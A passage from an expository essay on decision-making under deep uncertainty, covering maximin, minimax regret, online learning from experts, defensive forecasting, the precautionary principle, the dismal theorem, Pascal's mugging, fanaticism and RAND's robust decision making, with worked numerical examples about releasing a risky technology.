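| Staged release if dangerous | Prior that matches maximin | Prior that matches minimax regret |
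|---|---|---|
| −60 | 54% or more | 54% |
| −10 | 87.5% or more | 9% |

Better safeguards raise one of these numbers and lower the other, so neither can be what the society believes about the technology. Maximin still recommends abandonment, because −10 is worse than 0, but only a more pessimistic forecaster would now agree. Minimax regret now recommends mixing staged release with a small chance of immediate release, as a forecaster whose probability is about 9% might.

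Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, use a Bayesian model to predict how patients will respond to treatments. For measurements that could vary, such as cholesterol, they allow any value within a set distance of the reading and choose the treatment whose worst outcome is best. They describe this as a game against an adversary, but they are explicit that the adversary is a technical device for deriving guarantees, and they don't necessarily assume that one exists.

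The matching prior is still a useful check on a worst-case rule. If every expert puts the danger below 30%, a society that abandons the technology is acting as if it were more pessimistic than any of them, and it should be able to explain why.

### Following experts

When a person faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, she can learn from the results without assuming anything about what produces them. Suppose that N experts give advice in each of T rounds, and that following an expert's advice in any round results in a loss between 0 and 1. She wants her total loss to be close to that of the best expert, although she can't know in advance which expert that will be.

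In the multiplicative-weights method, a forecaster starts by giving each expert a weight of 1. After each round, she multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets how quickly she reacts to losses. She then picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows that expert's advice in the next round.

The proof that this works tracks the total weight, which begins at N. In a round where her average loss is ℓ, the total shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) of its previous size. If the best expert's losses add up to L*, that expert's own weight ends at e^(−ηL*), which can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms, her total average loss L satisfies

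L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side equal to

√((T ln N)/2).

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, she loses at most about 34 units more than the best expert, or 0.034 per round. This holds even if an adversary sets the losses, as long as the adversary can't foresee her random draws.

Some ways of scoring forecasts allow stronger guarantees. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a method whose total Brier score is never more than (ln N)/2 above that of the best of N experts, however many rounds there are. With 10 experts, the gap is at most about 1.15.

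For logarithmic scores, the limit is ln N, and ordinary Bayesian updating achieves it. Suppose a Bayesian starts by giving each of 10 experts a 10% chance of being right. Her probability for the whole sequence of results is the average of the experts' probabilities, so it is at least a tenth of the best expert's. Her total score is then worse than the best expert's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. This guarantee holds even if all 10 experts are wrong about how the world works, so a Bayesian method can have a worst-case justification that doesn't depend on the prior being true.

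For one-off events, these guarantees are of little use. With 10 experts and one round, the multiplicative-weights bound is 1.07 and the Brier bound is 1.15, but the most anyone can lose in a single round is 1. The logarithmic bound does limit the loss in a single round, but only weakly. If the best expert gave the actual result a probability of 50%, the forecaster is guaranteed to have given it at least 5%.

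The multiplicative-weights bound falls to 0.05 per round after 461 rounds, so a government that makes one decision a year would need more than four centuries to reach it.

If a loss of 1 stands for a catastrophe, a bound of 34 units allows up to 34 more catastrophes than the best expert would have had. The calculation also compares her with the best expert on the same sequence of losses. Following another expert's advice in the first decade might have changed the second, and the bound doesn't cover that.

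Even over many rounds, her results may be poor if all the experts predict badly. Perdomo and Recht stress that nobody can guarantee in advance that the standard of comparison will be good.

### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about what produces it.

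A forecaster who doesn't randomize can fail completely. An adversary could make it rain on every day when she gives rain a chance below 50%, and on no others. If she draws her forecast at random from two neighbouring numbers, such as 49% and 51%, the adversary has to choose the weather without knowing which one she will announce.

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced a simple way to construct such forecasts, called "defensive forecasting", in 2005. The forecaster corrects her past errors and makes no attempt to foresee anything. In Perdomo and Recht's easiest example, she only wants her average forecast to match the share of rainy days. Let S be the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of her forecasts. If she now forecasts p and the result is y (1 for rain, 0 for dry), the square of the new total is

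(S + y − p)² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

She forecasts 1 if S is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle term then can't be positive, whether or not it rains, so the square grows by at most 1 per day. After T days, her average forecast is within 1/√T of the share of rainy days.

This rule amounts to forecasting no rain on the first day and then predicting each day whatever happened the day before. The gap is never more than 1/T. But suppose it rains on the first day and every second day after that. The forecaster then predicts no rain on every wet day and certain rain on every dry one. After 100 days, every forecast has been wrong, even though the average forecast of 50% exactly matches the fraction of days with rain.

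Full calibration is a stricter test, because a forecaster's predictions have to match the results separately on the days when she says 10%, 20% and so on. Perdomo and Recht meet it by tracking errors near each forecast value and then rounding at random. A forecast of 87.5%, for example, becomes 85% or 90% with equal probability. Their guarantee needs a lot of data to be useful. With 1,000 forecasts in steps of 10%, the number of rainy days among those given the same forecast could still differ from the number predicted by as much as 326, at 95% confidence. The actual difference would usually be smaller.

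A forecaster can pass some tests without using any data. Suppose she must name a temperature each day, and the actual temperature must stay below it on 90% of days. Perdomo and Recht point out that she can meet this target by naming the highest conceivable temperature on nine days out of ten and the lowest on the tenth.

A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything. Good resolution is better evidence, because some sequences contain no pattern and so no method can guarantee good resolution on every sequence.

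Forecasts built this way can still help people make decisions. Perdomo and Recht show that someone who treats suitable defensive forecasts as true probabilities, and picks the best action for each, will do nearly as well on average as if they had always taken the single action that was best in hindsight. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) give a method that takes a collection of simple prediction rules and, on every sequence, achieves a Brier score close to that of their best combination. If the rules also meet a condition that roughly amounts to beating chance consistently, the method's error rate falls towards zero.

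All of these methods can correct errors only after the results are known, so they can't improve a probability for 2100 in time for a decision today.

### Adding a forecast to a guarantee

Some worst-case guarantees apply to a single case. In the ski-rental problem, a skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for 100, and she doesn't know how many days she will ski. With perfect foresight, she would buy on the first day if she were going to ski more than 100 days and rent otherwise.

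Suppose a skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for 100, and has no forecast of how many days she will ski. Her best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If she stops skiing before day 100, she has paid the minimum. Otherwise she pays 199 when 100 would have been enough, so she never pays more than twice the minimum. Buying earlier or later has a worse worst case. If she buys on day 50 and never skis again after that day, she pays 149 instead of 50. If she waits until day 150, she may pay 249 instead of 100. Picking the day at random, with suitable probabilities, can lower her expected cost to at most about 1.58 times the minimum.

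Now suppose she has a forecast of the season's length and no idea how good it is. If she follows it, she may rent for 1,000 days when she could have bought skis for the price of 100 days' rent. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; the full version of a 2018 conference paper) offers a compromise. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is for at least 100 days, she buys on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ. She pays at most 1 + λ times the minimum if the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ times the minimum if it is wrong.

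With λ = 1/2, she buys on day 50 or day 200.

| Forecast | Actual season | She pays | Minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | 80 days | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

Someone still has to choose λ, and this is where probability comes back in. Suppose she thinks the forecast is right with probability r and assumes the worst whenever it is wrong. The average of the two limits is

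r(1 + λ) + (1 − r)(1 + 1/λ),

which is smallest when λ = √((1 − r)/r). So λ = 1/2 suits someone who thinks the forecast has an 80% chance of being right. At 50%, the best choice is λ = 1, which means ignoring the forecast and buying on day 100. If her estimate of r turns out to be much too high, the limit of 1 + 1/λ still protects her.

Protecting against a bad forecast means doing less well when the forecast is good, even if the forecast is a full probability distribution. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves a tradeoff of this kind for a purchase price of b. If a method's extra cost is at most of order √b when the forecast is exact, the method must risk an extra cost of at least order b log b when the forecast is badly wrong.

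The skier's guarantee doesn't depend on her skiing for hundreds of seasons. She pays in small instalments, learns each morning whether the season has continued, and can switch to buying at any time. A long-term decision with the same features can have a similar guarantee. A government might rent temporary flood barriers each winter until it has spent as much as a permanent wall would cost, and then build the wall. If the barriers work as well as the wall, it would never spend more than about twice the least it could have spent. The release decision lacks these features, because a single irreversible step can bring the whole loss.

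### Learning when every model is wrong

The experts' guarantee doesn't require any of them to be right, but it compares the learner only with those experts. Bayesian learners usually hope for more, that evidence will lead them to the truth. That requires the truth to be among their hypotheses, and when it isn't, they can become nearly certain of something false. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. One side will typically lead by about 80 tosses. Each toss in that lead multiplies the odds by 1.5, so she ends up favouring one false hypothesis over the other by more than 100 trillion to one.

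The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and others have been developing infra-Bayesianism since 2020 to try to deal with this problem. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain that an agent can't have a complete model of the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and others at least as complex. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes the world only partly. For each action, it gives a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and allows any outcome consistent with at least one of them.

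*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them. People are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did last week, so a hypothesis about the house gives only a set of probability distributions for their behaviour. Such a hypothesis can be true even though nobody could write down a complete model of the people in the house.

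The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. If she did, she could choose the action with the highest guaranteed average reward, which is the maxmin expected utility rule from the last section. Call that reward V*. Her regret after T rounds is

T × V* − (her total expected reward).

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a method for one class of these problems. Appel and Kosoy later improved the bound on the agent's total shortfall from V* over T rounds. The bound grows roughly with the square root of T, more slowly than T itself, so the agent's average reward approaches V* or better.

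Appel and Kosoy chose the modest target V* because the usual target, matching the best action in hindsight, can be unattainable. In some problems where each round has several steps, a learner pursuing it faces regret that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Infra-Bayesian updating also offers an answer to the puzzle about dilation, in which a person planned to accept a bet on a coin whatever her friend reported, but found it too risky after either report. If she is an infra-Bayesian and hears "match", she still counts what her plan would have earned if the friend had said "mismatch". The total is $2.50 under every distribution if she accepts the bet, but could be as low as −$2.50 if she refuses. She therefore carries out the plan. Elga could repeat his objection that a possibility she has ruled out shouldn't affect what she does now.

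The theory still has little practical evidence behind it. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems with a finite number of outcomes. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than conventional agents, as one would hope from a method designed around the worst case. Computation is another obstacle. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient method for one special case, but proves that several slight generalizations of that case are NP-hard.

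The true partial description must also be among the learner's hypotheses, so the theory weakens the Bayesian assumption but doesn't remove it. In the simplest version, each round starts afresh, so the learner can recover from a bad action. The guarantee doesn't cover a world in which trying one action could end the series of rounds.

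## When one outcome is a catastrophe

Legal systems around the world have adopted a form of worst-case reasoning known as the precautionary principle, under which people should guard against a serious harm even if nobody has proved it will happen. Supporters often cite asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the danger because they had no scientific proof that asbestos causes lung disease. By the time they had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

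### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This removes one excuse for doing nothing but requires little action. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone can take no precautions and still comply, as long as they don't cite scientific uncertainty as the reason.

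The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has called weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial because everyone already follows them, though the history of asbestos suggests otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks they have some force as a test of decision-making methods. A method fails the test if it leads to inaction whenever the science is uncertain, and cost-benefit analysis can fail it when nobody can supply the probabilities it needs.

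About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread Conference in 1998. They held that people should take "precautionary measures" whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even without full proof of cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. Turner and Hartzell object that "precautionary measures" could mean giving up the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm or repairing it afterwards. In the release decision, abandoning the release and carrying it out in stages would both qualify.

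People can even disagree about which option is the cautious one. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. In the table, the death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals has a value of −5.

| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
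|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Doing nothing is the maximin choice, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Adding iron is the minimax regret choice, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks maximin is the right interpretation of precaution, while other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

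### Rawls's conditions

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when maximin is a reasonable form of precaution. He took his conditions from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, note that Rawls knew maximin was often a poor rule. He argued only that it was rational in the special situation he described.

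Gardiner recommends maximin when nobody has reliable probabilities, when the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and when the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes. He also requires the threats to be realistic.

The release decision meets the condition about probabilities only if the experts know very little. If they agree that the danger is between 2% and 30%, as in the earlier example, the society knows enough to rule out abandonment, because abandonment has the highest expected value only when the danger is above 54%.

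The condition about gains is harder to meet. Abandonment guarantees 0, so the society would have to care little about gaining 70 or 100 points. But the points are supposed to measure how much people care, and a gain of 100 is a third the size of the worst loss. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. In that case −300 is the wrong entry for the worst outcome, because a large enough gain can outweigh any finite loss.

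Immediate release has a possible outcome of −300, which is presumably unacceptable. An outcome of −60 is less clearly unacceptable. If the society could accept it, Gardiner's principle gives no reason to prefer abandonment to staged release.

When a decision does meet all of these conditions, a forecaster will usually agree with Gardiner. Suppose the technology is a food additive that would bring a gain of only 1 point if harmless, whether or not the society stages its release. The expected value of staged release is then 1 − 61q, where q is the probability of danger, and immediate release does worse. Abandonment is therefore best whenever q is above about 1.6%. Gardiner and the forecaster would disagree only about smaller dangers, and he would dismiss some of those as unrealistic. (Harsanyi conceded much the same when he accepted maximin in cases where it costs little expected utility.)

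Sunstein eventually offered a qualified defence of the rule. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but gives four conditions under which it is attractive. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though he notes that conventional cost-benefit analysis may also recommend eliminating such cases. Maximin matters more when nobody can assign probabilities to a possible catastrophe, and he has suggested that regulators might then do well to follow it. He is still not sure. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) describes his conclusion as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

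### Precaution against everything

Sunstein's best-known objection is to strong versions of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that every option, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. A rule against taking such risks therefore forbids every option, and he calls it "literally paralyzing".

The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar argument. He considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires precautions, and compared it to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God in case unbelievers suffer forever. Critics of Pascal replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe in order to avoid suffering. Manson pointed out that any precaution might likewise lead to a catastrophe.

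The release decision shows how much this matters. Suppose someone points out that there might be a pandemic that only this technology could stop.

| | Harmless, no pandemic | Dangerous | Pandemic | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −300 | 50 | −300 |
| Release in stages | 70 | −60 | 50 | −60 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | −400 | −400 |

The maximin choice was abandonment before, but now it is staged release, even though nobody has learned anything new about the technology's dangers and the probability of the pandemic may be one in a billion.

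Another critic could add a state in which criminals are ready to steal the technology during a staged release. In that state, staged release results in −500, while immediate release and abandonment each result in 0. The worst results are then −300 for immediate release, −500 for staged release and −400 for abandonment, so maximin recommends immediate release. Minimax regret, which favoured staged release when the list included the pandemic but not this state, also switches to immediate release.

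A small chance of a pandemic would barely change a forecaster's decision. If its probability is one in 10,000, the danger at which she abandons the technology rises from 53.85% to 53.88%.

The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's objection assumes that any risk is enough to trigger the principle and that acting is typically about as risky as not acting. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and in many historical cases the risks were far from equal. This is a good reply for asbestos, but not for decisions in which both sides can point to a possible catastrophe.

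Steigleder and colleagues think climate policy is one of these. The philosopher Henry Shue had used Rawls's conditions to argue for rapid cuts in emissions, assuming that people living today could bear the costs. Steigleder and colleagues reply that nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like or how to build one in time, and that measures against warming may also carry catastrophic risks.

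### Keeping far-fetched states off the list

Defenders of precaution usually respond by excluding far-fetched threats. Gardiner considers only "realistic" outcomes, and Shue sets an "anti-paranoia requirement". But Turner and Hartzell see a problem with any such threshold. If the slightest hint of harm is enough, almost everything counts as a threat, but if the principle requires solid evidence of harm, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases for which people wanted it.

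The philosopher David Resnik tries to define plausibility without using probability. He would judge a threat by scientific arguments, using criteria such as coherence, explanatory power and precedent. He accepts that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost certainly won't happen. His test may therefore readmit the troublesome states. Deadly pandemics have many precedents, so the pandemic in the table could pass even if it was extremely unlikely.

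A numerical threshold would exclude such states more reliably. Suppose the society ignores any state with a probability below 0.1%. It then has to estimate the pandemic's probability, and maximin was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary. A pandemic with a probability of 0.11% could determine the decision, while one at 0.09% would be ignored. The result also depends on how people divide the states. A pandemic with a probability of 0.2% would be considered, but if an analyst lists four possible viruses separately, at 0.05% each, the society would ignore all four.

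This still requires less precise probabilities than forecasting does. Experts who can't decide whether the probability of a catastrophe is 2% or 30% can agree that it is above 0.1%.

A gentler approach is to give bad outcomes extra weight without letting the worst one decide everything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that avoidance of risk is a better basis for precaution than dislike of unknown probabilities. One way to model this is to start with an act's worst result and add the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. In the original table, this gives staged release a value of

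−60 + 130 × (1 − q)².

The society would then abandon the technology if q were above about 32%, instead of 54%. A pandemic with a probability of one in a million would hardly affect the choice. But the society would need probabilities from the start.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves impossibility results for two plausible formulations of the principle. These results show how difficult it is to make the principle consistent with any trade between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. People make such trades all the time. For example, international flights slightly increase the chance that a new disease will spread around the world, but few people would ban them for that reason.

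### The dismal theorem

Expected utility handles unlikely states well when losses are moderate. The economist Martin Weitzman showed, in an argument about climate change, that it handles them poorly when losses have no limit. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2008) examines what happens when people must learn how uncertain the future is from limited evidence. Its main result became known as the "dismal theorem" after the paper appeared in a journal in 2009.

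Suppose an economist is predicting the ratio of future consumption to today's. She assumes that the logarithm of this ratio follows a bell curve centred on zero (no change), but she has to estimate the curve's spread (its standard deviation) from ten observations. She estimates a spread of 0.1, or roughly 10%.

If that estimate were exact, there would be about a one in 10²³ chance of consumption falling by at least ten spreads, to 37% of today's level or less. But the true spread could be larger. If she starts by treating every value of the spread's logarithm as equally likely and then updates on the ten observations, the chance is about one in 1.3 million.

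For even larger losses, her probabilities also fall much more slowly than a bell curve's. They fall roughly as a fixed power of the distance from the centre, a pattern statisticians call a "fat" tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains fat after any finite number of them.

To turn this into expected utility, she needs to know how much an extra pound is worth to people in each possible future. Economists commonly assume that it is worth more to people who have less. Suppose its value is proportional to one over the square of consumption, so that it is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much. Each additional fall of one spread then multiplies the value of a pound by about 1.22. This exponential growth eventually outpaces any decline in probability at a fixed power. When she multiplies the value of a pound after each possible fall by the probability of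 that fall and adds up the results, the total is infinite. According to the calculation, people today should give up almost everything they have to provide one more certain pound in the future.

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

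The example shows why the second condition is doubtful. Beyond small changes, worse outcomes at first contribute less and less to the total, because their probability falls faster than the value of a pound rises. Contributions start growing again only when people consume less than about 0.4% of what they do today. The total is infinite only because of futures below that level, where nobody has evidence that the formula for the value of a pound still holds.

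If the value of an extra pound has an upper limit, the total is finite. If that limit is a million times today's value, the futures bad enough to reach it add only about five billionths of today's value to the total. But if the spread estimated from the ten observations had been 1 instead of 0.1, those futures would add about 20 times today's value. So even with a limit, the tail may still dominate the decision if the uncertainty is wide enough.

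Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. He had argued in the original paper that we know too little to put narrow enough bounds on the damage from climate change, and this concern does not depend on the infinite result. Nordhaus agreed that tail events are important and found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

### Pascal's mugging

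Very large finite values can cause similar trouble. In a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky called "Pascal's mugging", a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim pays him. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned this into a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a magical reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal would give up the equivalent of one happy day for an expected gain of 100, and he can't find a flaw in the mathematics.

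Pascal could reply that larger promises deserve less belief. If his credence started low enough and fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would be worth his wallet. But he would have to be certain that it should fall this fast, because if he gave any chance to a rule under which it fell more slowly, the mugger could get the wallet by promising enough.

Credal sets provide only partial protection. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility will turn down the promise if her range of credences goes low enough. But she will give in to Yudkowsky's version, in which the mugger makes a threat, because refusing then has its lowest expected value at the highest credence in her range.

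*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version of the mugging that involves no magic. The mugger wants Pascal to buy him a pint, and his argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. This is closer to a real decision. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 1% and 6%, which are not tiny, but one person's donation might change that chance by less than one in a trillion.

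A tiny chance of making a difference isn't always a reason to dismiss an argument. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such arguments with the case for voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but few people think that voting because the result matters to millions is an example of Pascal's mugging.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the difficulty isn't specific to expected utility. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years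 of life with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

Someone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first is "reckless", because she would give up something certain for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. If she refuses one of the trades, she is "timid", because she passes up a huge gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. If she thinks every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first, she has to give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these three flaws.

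Maximizing expected years of life is reckless because it means accepting every trade, since each one multiplies the expected number by 9.99. Putting an upper limit on utility makes a person timid. Once the years on her ticket are worth 99.95% of the limit, she will refuse to have her chance multiplied by 0.999, however many years the trade would add.

A lower limit on utility has the opposite effect when the outcomes are bad. If a disaster's utility is already close to the limit, making the disaster ten times worse barely lowers it. A government using such a scale would accept ten times as many deaths in a disaster in exchange for a very slightly lower chance of it happening.

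*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) concludes that people can do without formal decision theory when it leads to paradox, as humans have for almost all of their history. That is a sensible response to a paradox involving the devil, but it gives a society no method for deciding how much to spend on preventing an unlikely catastrophe.

### Fanaticism and its alternatives

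Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer in *In defence of fanaticism*. In his *Summary* of the paper, Riley Harris imagines a donor with £1,500. One charity would spend the money on distributing mosquito nets and would probably save a life. Another hopes to create computer simulations of brains that would let valuable lives continue indefinitely, though this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic gives to the second charity if the potential value is large enough.

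Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that rejecting it has worse consequences. A person who rejects it has to refuse attractive trades like the devil's, and her choices may depend on distant events that she can't affect. If she puts an upper limit on the total value of everything that ever happens, the value of an additional good depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. She might then need to study Egyptian history before choosing a charity. Wilkinson adds that the person may already know she would prefer a particular option whatever she learned, and still fail to prefer it now.

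Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their most general form, but he does not endorse fanaticism. According to a *Summary* of the paper, he thinks sceptics should prefer "permissivism", the view that a person's preferences can be incomplete in a way that is neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. The donor could then reasonably choose either charity, but would have little help deciding between them.

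The simplest alternative is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. One reason is that nobody can estimate them well. Pascal should have kept his wallet if the probability was one in 10 quintillion instead of one in 10 quadrillion, and he has no evidence that could distinguish the two. Both figures are also far below the chance that his reasoning contains a mistake.

But ignored risks can add up. Suppose that each of 10,000 laboratories has an independent one-in-two-million chance per year of causing a pandemic. If the threshold for ignoring a risk is one in a million, every laboratory can ignore its own, although together they have about a 0.5% chance per year of causing a pandemic.

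For people who still reject fanaticism, Tarsney suggests "quantile discounting", which ranks an act's possible outcomes from worst to best and gives less weight to the most extreme ones. Because the weights depend on the ranking, dividing a state into parts doesn't change the act's evaluation. But the rule also gives less weight to the unlikely catastrophes that most worry advocates of precaution.

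A forecaster who puts the danger in the release decision at 60% will abandon the technology, because staged release has an expected value of −8. Hearing about a one in a billion chance of the pandemic in the table won't change her mind, because it lowers the expected value of abandonment by less than a millionth of a point. To change it, someone would have to convince her that abandoning the technology would lose more than 8 billion points in a pandemic. A follower of maximin will change his mind as soon as the pandemic is on the list, however unlikely it is. Lobbyists can therefore sway him by inventing a bad enough scenario, so he needs some judgement of probability to keep such scenarios off his list. They can also sway the forecaster by inventing a large enough loss, unless she limits how much a loss can count.

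## Testing plans against many possible futures

In robust decision making, analysts test plans in thousands of simulated futures before asking how likely each future is. Researchers at RAND began developing the method in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that one of them was then working on climate change and the other on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes wanted to know how imperfect computer models could help planners prepare for the next war instead of the last one.

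In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert and colleagues ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They look for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values, though it may not be the best plan in any single future.

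### Leaving probability until last

Suppose a city takes all its water from one river. Its planners first list possible plans, such as keeping the present system, repairing leaks, or building a desalination plant. Then they list what they can't control, including river flow, population growth and energy prices. They also choose measures of success, such as cost and the number of years with shortages, and write a computer model that connects all of these.

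The computer then runs every plan through thousands of combinations of flow, growth and prices, and the planners look for what the failures have in common. They might find that the water-saving plan leads to shortages mainly when river flow falls by more than 20% and the population grows by more than 30%. The planners can revise the plan, for example by buying a site for the desalination plant now and building on it only if necessary, and then rerun the simulations.

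They ask about probability only at the end. If the plant costs $400 million and would prevent a shortage costing $2 billion, building it immediately pays off on average only if the chance of that dry, crowded future is above 20%. As in the release decision, experts need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below the threshold.

A follower of maximin would build the plant at once, because the worst result without it is a $2 billion shortage. Planners using the RAND method can decide that such a shortage is too unlikely to justify the plant's cost. A forecaster using expected utility would arrive at the same 20% threshold, but would normally begin by estimating probabilities for every combination of flow, growth and prices, including the many in which the choice of plan makes little difference. The RAND method requires fewer probabilities, and they can be rougher. But planners still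 have to judge whether the chance is above 20%, so the method is closer to expected utility than RAND's criticism of prediction might suggest.

### Describing the failures

Scenario discovery is a statistical search through thousands of simulated futures for a short description of the ones in which a plan fails. One common technique, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a small group at one extreme of a variable, such as the 5% with the highest river flow. At each step, it removes the group that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures.

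Analysts judge the resulting description by its coverage and its density. If the city's water-saving plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures, coverage is the share of those 200 failures that fit the description. Density is the share of all futures fitting the description in which the plan fails.

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
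| Flow falls by more than 20% | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| Flow falls by more than 20% and population grows by more than 30% | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |

The longer description is a more reliable warning sign, but it misses 50 failures, some of which may have a different cause. The planners have to decide how many missed failures they can accept.

### Plans with triggers

A fixed plan rarely does well in every possible future. When Lempert and colleagues applied their method to economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, they found no fixed strategy that was robust. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend policies with built-in ways to change. Their example for climate policy is a "safety valve", which keeps emission cuts going but stops them from becoming too expensive.

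Planners who use adaptive pathways decide in advance what to monitor (signposts) and which readings will make them change course (triggers). They also map which later actions each early choice would leave open.

A trigger has to allow for the time a response takes. If the city needs four years to build its plant and the reservoir would last three years in a severe drought, waiting for the drought to begin before building would leave the city without water for a year. An earlier trigger avoids this, but it will sometimes go off during a dry spell that ends without becoming a severe drought, and the city will have paid for a plant it doesn't need.

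### The Colorado River

One of the most extensive uses of these methods was the Colorado River Basin Study, which the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began in 2010 and completed in 2012. Nearly 40 million people depended on the river. A 1922 agreement and a 1944 treaty had promised the states and Mexico a total of 16.5 million acre-feet of its water a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,230 cubic metres.) RAND's *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* describes how its analysts helped find the system's weaknesses and compare remedies.

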